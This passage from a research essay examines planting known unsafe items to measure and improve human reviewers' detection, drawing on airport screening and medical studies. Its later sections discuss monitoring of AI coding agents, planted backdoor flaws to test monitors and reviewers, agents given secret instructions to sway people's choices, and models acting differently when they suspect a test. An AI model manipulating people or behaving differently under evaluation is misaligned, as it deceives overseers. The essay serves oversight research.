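| Placement artifact | 3% | 37% | 17% |
| Alignment artifact | 6% | 25% | 15% |
| Either artifact, or both | 7% | 45% | 24% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 3% | 56% | 26% |
| Any of these faults | 8% | 65% | 34% |

Later papers cite figures from different rows of this table. "About one in six" is the share with one kind of artifact, 24% is the share with either kind, and "a third" also includes unrealistic scenarios. Buser and colleagues write at one point that about a third of the images contain artifacts and look unrealistic, but only about 16% had both problems.

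Most of the faults were in images of trays. The study's text reports that 42% of the images showed bags, but the percentages in the table are consistent only if the share was somewhat more than half. The researchers recommend projecting more threats into bags but keeping some in trays, because screeners might stop paying attention to trays if they never found threats there.

No image had an average rating of five or more for unrealistic colour, size, resolution, distortion or edges. But screeners could only report faults they noticed. They rarely see a real bomb on an X-ray, so they might not know if the colour of a projected one is slightly wrong.

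### Do the faults inflate the score?

Unrealistic images also tended to be easy. Images of bags containing threats looked more realistic when the threat was at an angle that made it harder to recognize, when other objects overlapped it more, and when the bag was more complex. Screeners might therefore have a high catch rate on unrealistic images because the angles are easy, even if no screener uses the artifacts as a clue.

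To separate the two, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 83 other screeners search the same 600 bags and trays. Each screener searched one set of images, some with the projected threat and some without. The analysis accounted for viewing angle, overlap and the complexity of the bag. Alignment artifacts raised the detection rate by about 6.5 percentage points, but placement artifacts had no measurable effect.

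Only about one image in six had an alignment artifact, so removing them all would raise the miss rate at that airport only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%. However, this estimate comes from a simulated task in which a quarter of the images contained a threat, far more than at work. The analysis also didn't estimate the effect of unrealistic scenarios, which were more common than either kind of artifact. These can make a threat easy to find however well the software has drawn it, as when a gun lies on top of a purse.

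Suppose screeners caught all of the 34% of images with a fault, and caught the rest at the 79% rate that Buser and colleagues reported for covert tests. They would score about 86%, which is a rough upper limit on the score that all the faults together could produce. Unrealistic images alone would therefore not quite explain a TIP score of 90%. The remaining difference could come from how well the testers hid the items, or from screeners' familiarity with the library.

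### Testing whether people can tell them apart

Before using a set of planted items, organisers can test whether anything distinguishes them from real unsafe items. They pair each planted item with a real one of the same type and ask experienced reviewers which is planted. Reviewers who can't tell will be right about half the time. Organisers can also train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. A classifier may detect patterns that people miss, such as slightly shorter sentences in planted texts.

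Real unsafe items are scarce, so the organisers can also compare planted safe texts with ordinary safe texts from the queue, which are plentiful. If people or a classifier can tell these apart, they are using a clue unrelated to harm, which probably comes from how the organisers wrote or inserted the planted texts.

Organisers who ask only whether a planted item "looks real" may miss faults that a more specific question would reveal. In the airport rating study, screeners judged 14% of images to look artificial in general, but they identified artifacts in 24% when asked about particular kinds.

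A set of planted items can pass the test and still be unrepresentative, partly because a small test can easily miss a small fault. Suppose one planted item in six has an obvious sign that it was planted and the rest are perfect. A judge who spots every sign and guesses otherwise will be right 58% of the time. With 100 pairs, the organisers would have about a one in three chance of distinguishing this from guessing. They would need about 280 pairs for an 80% chance.

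A test in which judges try to pick the planted item from a pair can miss unrepresentative items. The real items usually come from past catches, so planted texts may look just like the unsafe texts that reviewers have caught but nothing like those they have missed. Matching the pairs by type also keeps the test from showing whether the planted set has the wrong proportion of each type. And a judge who sees a few hundred pairs has less chance to learn the subtle clues that an item is planted than a reviewer who gets feedback on planted items every day for a year.

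Recall scores may still be accurate even if judges can spot the planted items. Screeners noticed placement artifacts in 17% of images, but the artifacts didn't measurably help them find the threats. To check whether a telltale sign affects recall, the organisers should make two versions of some items, with and without the sign, give them to different reviewers and compare the results.

### When reviewers remember the library

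An item with no telltale signs can still become recognizable through repetition. Suppose a reviewer remembers a share m of the planted texts from earlier queues and flags all of those, and catches the others at rate r. Her score is

m + (1 − m)r

If she remembers half of them and catches 60% of the rest, she scores 80%.

The organisers can estimate m by randomly dividing the library in half and keeping one half unused at first. Random division makes the halves about equally hard, so experts don't have to match new texts to old ones for difficulty. Months later, the organisers plant texts from both halves. If a reviewer catches 80% of the old texts and 60% of the new ones, m is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 50%. The 60% is the better estimate of her recall on real unsafe texts of the same types.

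This comparison detects memory for particular items, but a reviewer can also learn what a type of item looks like. A screener who has seen twenty projected gas sprays may recognize one she has never seen before. She would then do equally well on old and new images, and she would also be better at finding real gas sprays in passengers' bags. But her higher score would not measure how well she finds types of threat that the library lacks.

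### How planted items change what reviewers look for

Planted items can also influence where people look. In an experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students searched displays of 24 shapes for a letter T or O, hidden among Ls and Qs. In one block, the researchers added trials with a known target and feedback, and 80% of these contained the same letter. Eye tracking on displays without a target showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling that letter. If it was O, for example, they looked at the Qs before the Ls. This preference lasted for about the first 12 places they looked.

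In a related experiment, some participants got extra trials with only one of the two target letters. They got better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials, but their recall on the other letter neither improved nor measurably fell, so there is no clear evidence that planting one type of item makes people worse at finding others. But if every planted text in a queue contains harmful instructions, a reviewer could get better at finding those without getting better at finding insecure code, and the organisers would see only the improvement.

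More worryingly, reviewers may start to look for signs of planting instead of signs of harm. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners who concentrate on artifacts could miss real threats, which have none. Their experiment measured how artifacts affect the detection of projected threats, but not how often this happens. Still, a reviewer whose pay or job depends on her score would have a reason to look for signs of planting, because doing so would raise her score.

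Immediate feedback creates a further risk. In the earlier queue of 100,000 texts, the reviewer flagged 60 texts that weren't planted, and 20 of them were unsafe. Suppose that after each of these flags, she sees a message saying that the text was not planted. If nearly all the texts previously confirmed to her as unsafe were planted, she may take the message to mean that this text is safe and withdraw her flag. If she did this every time, she would lose all 20 of the unsafe texts she had caught, while her score on the planted texts stayed at 80%.

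Buser and colleagues warn of this mistake at airports, but staff there search or test the bag whatever the screener assumes. A text queue needs a similar safeguard. The software could prevent reviewers from withdrawing a flag after the message appears, and send every flagged text that wasn't planted to a second checker.

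## Does planting items make reviewers catch more real ones?

Planting items probably makes reviewers catch more real ones, if the organisers plant enough of them. In experiments, people who see more targets catch a larger share of the rare ones, mostly because they become more willing to flag items, so false alarms rise too. But in these experiments 40% or 50% of items were targets, at least for short stretches or among the items that came with feedback, whereas airports project threats onto only 1% to 4% of bags.

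### Bursts of common targets

In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues had participants search simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. Participants missed 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and 46% when only 2% did.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews several remedies the team tried next. Making people search for longer did not reduce misses. Two searchers together did no better than the better one alone, because both tended to miss the same weapons.

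Short bursts of common targets did help. People first trained on 300 bags, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and 2% of these contained a weapon. Ten times during this search, the researchers inserted a burst of 40 bags, half of them with a weapon, and gave feedback on all 40. People missed no larger a share of the weapons in the ordinary bags than in the bursts, but they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same.

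Caruso and colleagues explain that people got feedback only during the bursts, so they relied on the bursts to judge how common weapons were. They kept expecting weapons after each burst ended.

According to Chen and Howe, this expectation fades over a few dozen trials, so the bursts have to be frequent. The 2007 experiment used one burst for every 100 ordinary bags. On the same schedule, the earlier queue of 100,000 texts would need 1,000 bursts, or 40,000 extra texts. At thirty seconds per text, that would add more than 330 hours of reading to the original 800.

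### Planting steadily instead

Chen and Howe tested steady planting because the effect of a burst of planting wears off. They started with breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. They asked whether it would be better to have one radiologist read each mammogram and use the time saved for planted cancers.

Chen and Howe tested the idea on volunteers who were not radiologists. In the first experiment, people searched patches of visual noise for a faint letter T, which appeared in 4% of the images. In the planting condition, each person searched half as many of these images, plus extra images that all contained a T, so that 44% of the images they saw had one. Chen and Howe told these volunteers about the extra images and why they were there, and gave feedback only on those.

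People who got planted Ts probably caught more of the real ones. Chen and Howe repeatedly resampled their data and put the odds of this at about nine to one. They put the odds that false alarms rose at six to one, and the odds that sensitivity improved at only about three to one. People who got planted Ts also searched longer before deciding there was no T, averaging 23 seconds compared with 14.

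The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours and were easy to confuse with the background. People again probably caught more real targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity showed no sign of improving. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic.

Only 13 people searched with planted targets in each experiment, and planting was compared with using a second reader, so it might still be better than one reader working without it. The experiments suggest that planting can make people more willing to flag items even when they know about it in advance, so organisers who tell reviewers about the planting would not necessarily lose the effect.

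### Newly trained screeners

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested a burst of frequent threats on American screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-ray images. Threats were rare in the first three sets, common in the fourth and rare again in the fifth.

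The screeners detected threats better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. They had become more willing to flag items, but according to Chen and Howe their sensitivity had also risen. A similar study of cytologists, who examine cell samples for signs of cervical cancer, found both changes too.

Practice could explain some of the improvement in the fifth set, because the set with common threats always came fourth. A second group who searched five sets with rare threats would have shown how much practice contributed. The fifth set also came immediately after the burst of common threats, so the result is weak evidence about a screener's recall later in the day, let alone a month later.

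### Readier to flag, or better at telling?

A burst can raise recall by loosening the criterion or by improving sensitivity, and only better sensitivity avoids extra false alarms.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a search with rare targets and one where about half the trials had a target. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Sensitivity did not change consistently. Smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, so 1.8 may be too high, but there is little doubt that the criterion becomes stricter. If rarity mainly makes people stricter, making targets more common should mainly make them less strict, as it did in the 2007 luggage experiment.

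Caruso and colleagues estimated that future studies could find anything from a large loss of sensitivity at low prevalence to a moderate gain, so the average may not hold for every group. The screeners and cytologists may be exceptions, and so may the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' hospital study, whose sensitivity seemed lower in the clinic than in the laboratory.

The looser criterion is unlikely to explain the higher sensitivity after a burst. Measured d′ went up in these two studies, whereas merely becoming more willing to flag items would lower it if the scores of unsafe items are more spread out than those of safe ones, as Sterchi and colleagues suggest.

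A change in criterion that makes reviewers flag more items is still worth having when misses are much worse than false alarms. Organisers can't easily get it by asking, since Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed rare tools far more often than common ones even after being warned not to answer "absent" automatically.

### Telling people they missed more than they did

Another way to loosen the criterion is to tell people falsely that they missed a target. In *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012), Schwark and colleagues told some participants this on trials that had no target. Those participants caught more of the real targets than others did, but also raised more false alarms.

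Schwark and colleagues think people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 does this in a queue of 10,000 items, 200 of them unsafe. She makes about 120 misses and 120 false alarms, so her recall is 40%. If the organisers then tell her about misses that never happened, she has to flag more items to restore the balance.

Planted items can have a similar effect without the lie, because the reviewer hears about some real misses as well as her false alarms.

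But the feedback has to be selective. Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion shifted further when they got feedback after every trial than when they got none. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

When an airport screener passes a bag and gets no message, she can infer that she hasn't missed a projection. In effect, she gets feedback on almost every bag, and most of it confirms that she was right to pass the bag. Organisers of a text queue could avoid this by reporting misses only at the end of a batch. Caruso and colleagues found no larger shift with feedback given in blocks, but all six of their results on block feedback came from one publication.

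### Labelling blood cells for prizes

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a review queue. It took place on DiagnosUs, a working platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether each white blood cell pictured was a *blast*, a cancerous cell.

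Epping and colleagues randomly assigned the platform's users to four groups. In every group, one image in three was a gold-standard item, an image with a known answer that the platform uses to score people and give them feedback. The rest were the images to be labelled, and participants got no feedback on them. Blasts made up 20% of the images to be labelled in all four groups. Among the gold-standard images, they made up 20% in two groups and 50% in the other two. In each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

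With 20% blasts in the feedback, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts among the images to be labelled, and flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. With 50%, they missed fewer blasts and flagged more healthy cells, so the two error rates were much closer. The images to be labelled were equally hard and had the same prevalence of blasts in all groups, so the mix of gold-standard images must have caused the change.

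Balanced feedback could have had this effect in two ways. It raised the overall share of blasts from 20% to 30%, so participants may have come to expect more of them. Or participants may have been responding to the prizes. Only gold-standard images counted towards these, and half of those images were blasts, so anyone who wanted to win should have labelled every image as if the chance of a blast were 50%. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. If the prizes caused most of the effect, planting would influence reviewers less when their scores on planted items have no consequences.

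Epping and colleagues then trained image-recognition models on the labels and tested them on other images with known answers. The models' errors followed the same pattern as the errors in the labels. For example, when blasts made up 20% of the feedback, yes-or-no labels pooled from nine people per image missed 28% of blasts, and models trained on those labels missed 24%. Models trained on labels from balanced feedback missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms.

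Two of the six researchers, Epping and Duhaime, list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, the company behind DiagnosUs. The company benefits if customers believe that better design can fix biased labels. A blast prevalence of 20% is also very high for a rare item, so the effect may be a different size in a queue where one text in 4,000 is unsafe.

### Seven votes can be worse than one

Taking the majority answer from several reviewers, a common response to unreliable reviewing, can miss more items than an average reviewer does alone. Epping and colleagues show this with data from an earlier experiment in which students classified the same kind of cell. When 10% of the cells were blasts, and the students knew it, an average student missed 51.1% of the blasts, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more.

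Suppose each of three reviewers catches a share p of the unsafe items, independently of the others. The majority catches an item when at least two of the three do, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote catches a larger share of unsafe items than a single reviewer's share, p, when p is above 50%, and a smaller share when p is below 50%. The loss is tiny just under 50% but grows quickly as p falls. If each reviewer independently catches 30% of unsafe items, a majority of three catches 22% and a majority of seven catches 13%.

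By the same arithmetic, a majority vote amplifies a moderate gain from planting. If planted items raised each reviewer's recall from 40% to 60%, the recall of a majority vote among seven reviewers would rise from 29% to 71%. Real reviewers tend to miss the same items, so both the losses and the gains would usually be smaller than this.

### Moving the cutoff afterwards

Epping and colleagues also used the gold-standard images to correct people's answers after the fact. This works only with probabilities. If p is someone's estimate that a cell is a blast, the corrected estimate f(p) comes from

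ln[f(p)/(1 − f(p))] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

They chose the α and β that made the corrected estimates best match the known answers on the gold-standard images. A positive β raises every estimate. For example, with α at 1 and β at 1.1, an estimate of 25% becomes 50%.

They applied the correction to each person's estimates and then, in one version, again to the average of nine people's estimates. The results below are for the groups whose feedback contained 20% blasts.

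| Source of the label | Blasts missed | Healthy cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35% to 40% | 10% to 15% |
| One person, corrected | about 60% | about 3% |
| Average of nine corrected people | about 55% | under 3% |
| Average of nine corrected people, corrected again | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting individuals made the misses worse. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person had seen too few gold-standard images for the correction to be stable, and that it can go too far when blasts are uncommon.

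The second correction worked because the averages were too low. About three-quarters of the images with an average estimate between 29% and 43% were blasts, but a 50% cutoff counted them all as healthy. If blasts make up 20% of the images and nine people each say 35%, each person's estimate is above the base rate, so all nine have seen some sign of a blast. Nine such estimates are much stronger evidence than one, but their average is still 35%.

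Planted items can therefore raise recall without making reviewers more willing to flag items, because organisers can use the results to decide which doubtful items to treat as unsafe. They would need several reviewers for each text, which is expensive in a long queue. They would also have to account for any difference between the shares of planted and real texts that are unsafe. In this experiment, the gold-standard images had the same share of blasts as the other images, but if half the planted texts are unsafe and only one real text in 4,000 is, the corrected probabilities will be far too high for the real texts. The organisers could still choose the cutoff that gives, say, 90% recall on the planted texts.

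Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of gold-standard items, one with the real prevalence to measure people's performance and one with more positives to train them. This is sensible when 20% of items are positive, but if only one text in 4,000 is unsafe, the measuring set would need 400,000 texts to include 100 unsafe ones.

### Is 3% enough?

The table shows how much the rate of planting could matter for the ideal reviewer from the earlier signal detection model, working through the queue of 100,000 texts with 25 unsafe ones. She has a d′ of 2, treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, and sets her criterion for the prevalence she expects.

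| Prevalence she expects | Planted texts needed | Recall | Real unsafe texts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% | none | under 0.1% | 0 | almost none |
| 3% | about 3,100 | 23% | about 6 | about 310 (0.3%) |
| 20% | about 25,000 | 62% | about 16 | about 4,500 (4.5%) |
| 50% | about 100,000 | 84% | about 21 | about 15,900 (16%) |

At the usual airport rate, she would still miss more than three-quarters of the unsafe texts. To match the rate in the bursts, the organisers would have to plant as many texts as the queue already holds.

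People shift their criteria less than the model's ideal reviewer does. In the 2007 luggage experiment, recall fell from 80% to 54% when prevalence dropped from 50% to 2%, whereas the ideal reviewer's recall would fall from 84% to 17%. Planting should therefore change recall and false alarms less than it does in the table.

But the luggage experiment shows the problem with the airport rate more directly. When weapons were rare, 2% of bags contained one, and people missed nearly half of the weapons. Airports that plant items to improve detection create a prevalence in the same range.

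The remedy can still help at an airport, where prevalence would otherwise be close to zero. In the model, raising prevalence from one in 4,000 to 3% produces more than half of the shift in criterion that raising it to 50% would. Mitroff and Biggs's airport game suggests that the worst losses occur at a prevalence below about 0.15%. If planting raised the prevalence of a type of threat from that range to above 1%, recall could rise a great deal.

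No experiment described here compares a prevalence near zero with 3%. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined compared a prevalence of 2% to 5% with one of about 50%. Buser and colleagues' airport scores don't provide the missing comparison either, because the screeners were already getting projections. Their 79% recall in covert tests might have been lower or the same without them.

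### Common plants and rarer threats

Even a high overall rate may not help reviewers catch every type of unsafe item. People who look for several kinds of target at once miss more of the rarer kinds, as happened in the earlier tool experiment with mixed targets. Psychologists call this the *relative prevalence effect*.

The 2007 team tested whether frequent decoys would help people find a rarer target. Chen and Howe report that adding a water bottle to 44% of the bags did not reduce the miss rate for a gun that appeared in 1% of them. When people were looking for any tool, however, frequent examples of one tool did help them find a rarer one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the same work but reports an improvement only from the bursts.

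A later experiment found a gain that may come mostly from guessing. In *The Low Prevalence Effect with Random Motion Stimuli* (2025), Peltier, Guillory and colleagues had people look for a letter T among moving shapes and press the space bar when they saw it. The T appeared in 10% of trials. For a second group, an L appeared in another 40% of trials, and people pressed the same key for either letter.

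| | T only | T or L |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Ts that people reported | 25% | 44% |
| Share of trials without a target where people pressed the key | 12% | 31% |

Both figures rose by 19 percentage points. Measured sensitivity was slightly lower in the group with two targets, though this could be due to chance. People pressed the same key for both letters and didn't have to point to what they had seen, so they probably made some of the extra "catches" without finding the T. The groups were also small, with 12 and 18 people.

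A reviewer who sees many planted pages of openly harmful instructions in a text queue may become more willing to flag anything odd, which could help her catch some insecure code. But she won't learn from them what a security hole looks like, and the probe-trials experiment described earlier suggests that practice with one target doesn't necessarily improve detection of another. Organisers who want to raise recall on insecure code should therefore plant examples of it.

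Getting each of four types to 3% of the queue takes about 13,600 planted texts, compared with 3,100 to reach 3% overall. The method can't directly raise the prevalence of a type that nobody has thought to plant.

### The price of the extra catches

Each further increase in planting adds more false alarms per extra catch than the last. In the table for the ideal reviewer, moving from an expected prevalence of 3% to 20% catches about ten more of the 25 unsafe texts and adds about 4,200 false alarms, or roughly 430 per extra catch. Moving from 20% to 50% adds about 2,100 per extra catch. If a second check takes five minutes, each extra catch requires 36 hours of checking in the first case and 171 hours in the second.

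Spending thirty-six hours may be reasonable to stop a text that could do serious damage, but probably not to stop a rude remark. If a false alarm only removes a safe text from a large training set, it wastes little more than the checker's time. In breast screening, a false alarm can lead to more tests for a healthy woman, which is partly why Chen and Howe rejected a false-alarm rate of 20%.

Too many false alarms can also undo the gain. They make real unsafe texts rare in the second checker's queue, so the checker is likely to miss some of them for the same reasons as the first reviewer. In the table's last row, only about 21 of the 15,900 unplanted texts that reach the checker are unsafe, or one in 760. Planting items in the checker's queue as well would show how many unsafe texts the checker misses.

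### Changing the task instead

Organisers may be able to reduce the prevalence effect without planting more items. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, each with about 40 adults, that replaced the usual question of whether a target was present with an instruction to pick the item most like the target on every trial, even if there was no target. People missed many more targets when they were rare under the ordinary instructions, but the researchers detected no such effect under the new ones.

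A text reviewer could similarly mark the most suspicious passage in every text. She would have to look through the whole text, and she couldn't fall into a habit of answering "safe". Someone would still have to decide which of the marked passages were unsafe, so a strict criterion could cause misses at that stage instead. Marking a passage also takes longer than pressing a key, which adds up over 100,000 texts.

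Rewards may help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were all equal. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. Organisers could still try giving more points for the types of planted item that reviewers see least often.

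## What has been measured in people who check AI output?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how many unsafe items trained staff miss when they read long queues of training data. (Epping and colleagues' participants labeled images for training models, but these were pictures of blood cells, not model output.) In the closest evidence, programmers who checked AI-written code missed more than half of the faults that the automatic checks didn't reveal. AI companies have disclosed a little about how much AI output their staff review, but almost nothing about how well the staff review it.

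### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write six small Python functions with the help of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. The participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated themselves intermediate programmers.

In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, the code failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the fault. In the last two, the code contained a *silent defect*, a fault the researchers had planted that the checks didn't detect. The code had to pass the checks before participants could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

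One silent defect was that the code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the total wasn't zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. They noticed another four but didn't manage to fix them. A reviewer in a queue only has to flag a fault, so the equivalent recall is 32 of 71, or about 45%.

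| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different fault | 5 |
| Saw evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 39 cases where participants didn't notice the defect, they had never produced any evidence of it. Most had done some extra checking, so they would have looked careful in an activity log.

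Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts contained a defect, so rarity can't explain these misses. In a queue where one text in 4,000 is unsafe, the prevalence effect could lower recall further. However, these participants were not professional reviewers, and one said they would have checked more carefully if the task had felt important.

The 45% also depends on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. More skilled programmers seemed to do better. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than the others.

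### Confidence was a poor guide

After each task, participants rated from one to five how confident they were that their code met all the requirements. For 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix, they gave a four or a five. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for unfixed ones. In the last three, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

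A manager who rechecked only the work that people rated three or lower would therefore have seen just nine of the 43 faulty pieces of code.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative. They averaged 4.14 when participants fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. But different people used the scale differently, so the ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks. A manager couldn't use them to tell which of two reviewers was more careful.

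People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have revealed the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded where participants looked and measured their heart rate and breathing, but none of these measurements reliably distinguished caught defects from missed ones. Planting the defects let the researchers identify misses that participants' confidence and the sensor data did not reveal.

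### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If that difference is real, the alertness that follows a known failure could disappear after just one task with correct code. Planted items would then do little for recall on real unsafe items further down the queue.

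But these numbers are too small to support that conclusion. The 11 tasks came from only six people. Even if each task were an independent trial, the 95% intervals would be 31% to 69% for the first rate and 2% to 38% for the second. Dissanayake and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.046 for the difference, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If participants had fixed two of the 11 defects, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would give a p-value of about 0.14.

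That extra success may be real. In the same study, the overall success rate after a visible failure was 40%, or 14 of 35 defects, but 12 and one add up to only 13.

There is another reason to doubt that fading alertness explains the result. When the silent defect came before the visible failure, participants fixed 39%. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, success should return to about that level, or four of the 11 defects. They fixed only one, so chance or weaker programmers in the group may have contributed. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but with six people, one or two beginners could change the result a great deal. Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. It is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it is too weak a basis for organisers to decide how often to plant items.

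The study also suggests that feedback at the end of a batch may help people catch defects. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognized the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. One participant recalled that after failing a task that had seemed to go well, they suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly.

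Reporting missed planted items at the end of a batch might have a similar effect. However, every participant saw their results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Feedback also did little to correct overconfidence, as average confidence on the tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

### How much do people at AI companies review?

Coding agents inside AI companies now do more work than any staff could read in full. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate that less than 0.01% of agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems and the automatic monitors that watch them.

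The estimate combines figures that the companies published. Anthropic reported that its monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts (records of an agent's work), or about 100,000 flags a week, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 of those, chosen after automatic filtering and AI summaries, or one in every one to two million. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer that 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding sessions went on to further review. The headline figure of 0.01% is the top of OpenAI's range, and Anthropic's share is at most about a hundredth of that.

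These figures are rough, and Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform. They also leave out people who read AI output for other reasons. An engineer checking whether a code change works, for example, may also notice something dangerous. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as its models write more code.

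Staff review some training material too. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in an *environment* that rewards its actions. Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, most of this training has resumed, but some high-risk environments will stay paused until people can review them. Reviewing environments resembles vetting training data more closely than reading agents' transcripts does, because a missed fault could affect what the model learns.

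None of these figures measures the share of faults that reviewers catch. Apollo has planted failures in real records of agents' work to test automatic monitors at both companies, but Pistillo and colleagues state that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They quote Anthropic as acknowledging in its August 2026 risk report that it had not extensively evaluated its summarizing and human review steps. They also note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

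### Planting flaws for both monitors and people

Pistillo and colleagues propose such a test, in which a company would plant flaws throughout its agents' activity, such as a code change that adds a backdoor, and report the share that neither the monitors nor the people caught. They cite two precedents: airport threat images, and American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. They warn that the results would probably overstate detection in ordinary work, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

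The proposed measure needs a more exact definition of "identified". Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws and its monitors flag 900 of them. Automatic filters pass 450 of those to human reviewers, who confirm 360. People also happen to find 20 of the 100 flaws the monitors missed.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share did neither monitors nor people identify? | 80 of 1,000 | 8% |
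| What share did no person confirm? | 620 of 1,000 | 62% |
| What share of the flaws sent to reviewers did they confirm? | 360 of 450 | 80% |

Taken literally, the proposal would put this company's miss rate at 8%, even though no person confirmed 62% of the flaws. Unless the monitors can stop a flaw by themselves, the 62% is more useful for judging the whole system. The 80% is the only one of these figures that measures the reviewers.

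Measuring the reviewers precisely would take a long time. If they read 50 transcripts a week and one in ten were planted, getting results on 100 planted transcripts would take 20 weeks. Reading the planted transcripts would take up two weeks of that time.

Measuring reviewers would be even harder if Anthropic planted flaws only at the start of the process, because only about one flag in 2,000 leads to a human review. A serious flaw should be much more likely to reach a reviewer than the average flag, but Anthropic would have to plant enough flaws to find out how much more likely. It could also put some flawed transcripts directly into the review queue to learn about the reviewers sooner.

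Apollo already runs similar tests on monitors and could gain work if governments required them. That doesn't affect the arithmetic behind its estimate, which anyone can repeat from the companies' figures.

A catch rate also does not measure how quickly anyone acts. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, an OpenAI monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They therefore propose measuring the delay too. Delay matters less for training data waiting in a queue, as long as nobody uses the data before the review is finished.

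The paper also proposes using planted flaws to test the managers who approve AI agents' proposals. A company would submit some deliberately bad proposals and count how many the managers rejected. As evidence of the problem, the paper cites a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The paper doesn't say how often people would have chosen it without the agents' influence, so it isn't clear how much the agents changed people's minds.

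### Giving an AI reviewer a false error rate

Many pipelines have an AI model check material before people see it, and planted errors can test that model too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 this way by having it review short financial briefs drafted by a smaller model. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and some contained one planted wrong figure, such as a number with two digits swapped.

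The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. In its prompt, each lookup took three minutes and an error that reached the client counted as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking everything took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contained an error.

When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it nearly always checked either nothing or everything. At a 2% error rate, it made no lookups in three-quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and at 10% and above it always checked every line.

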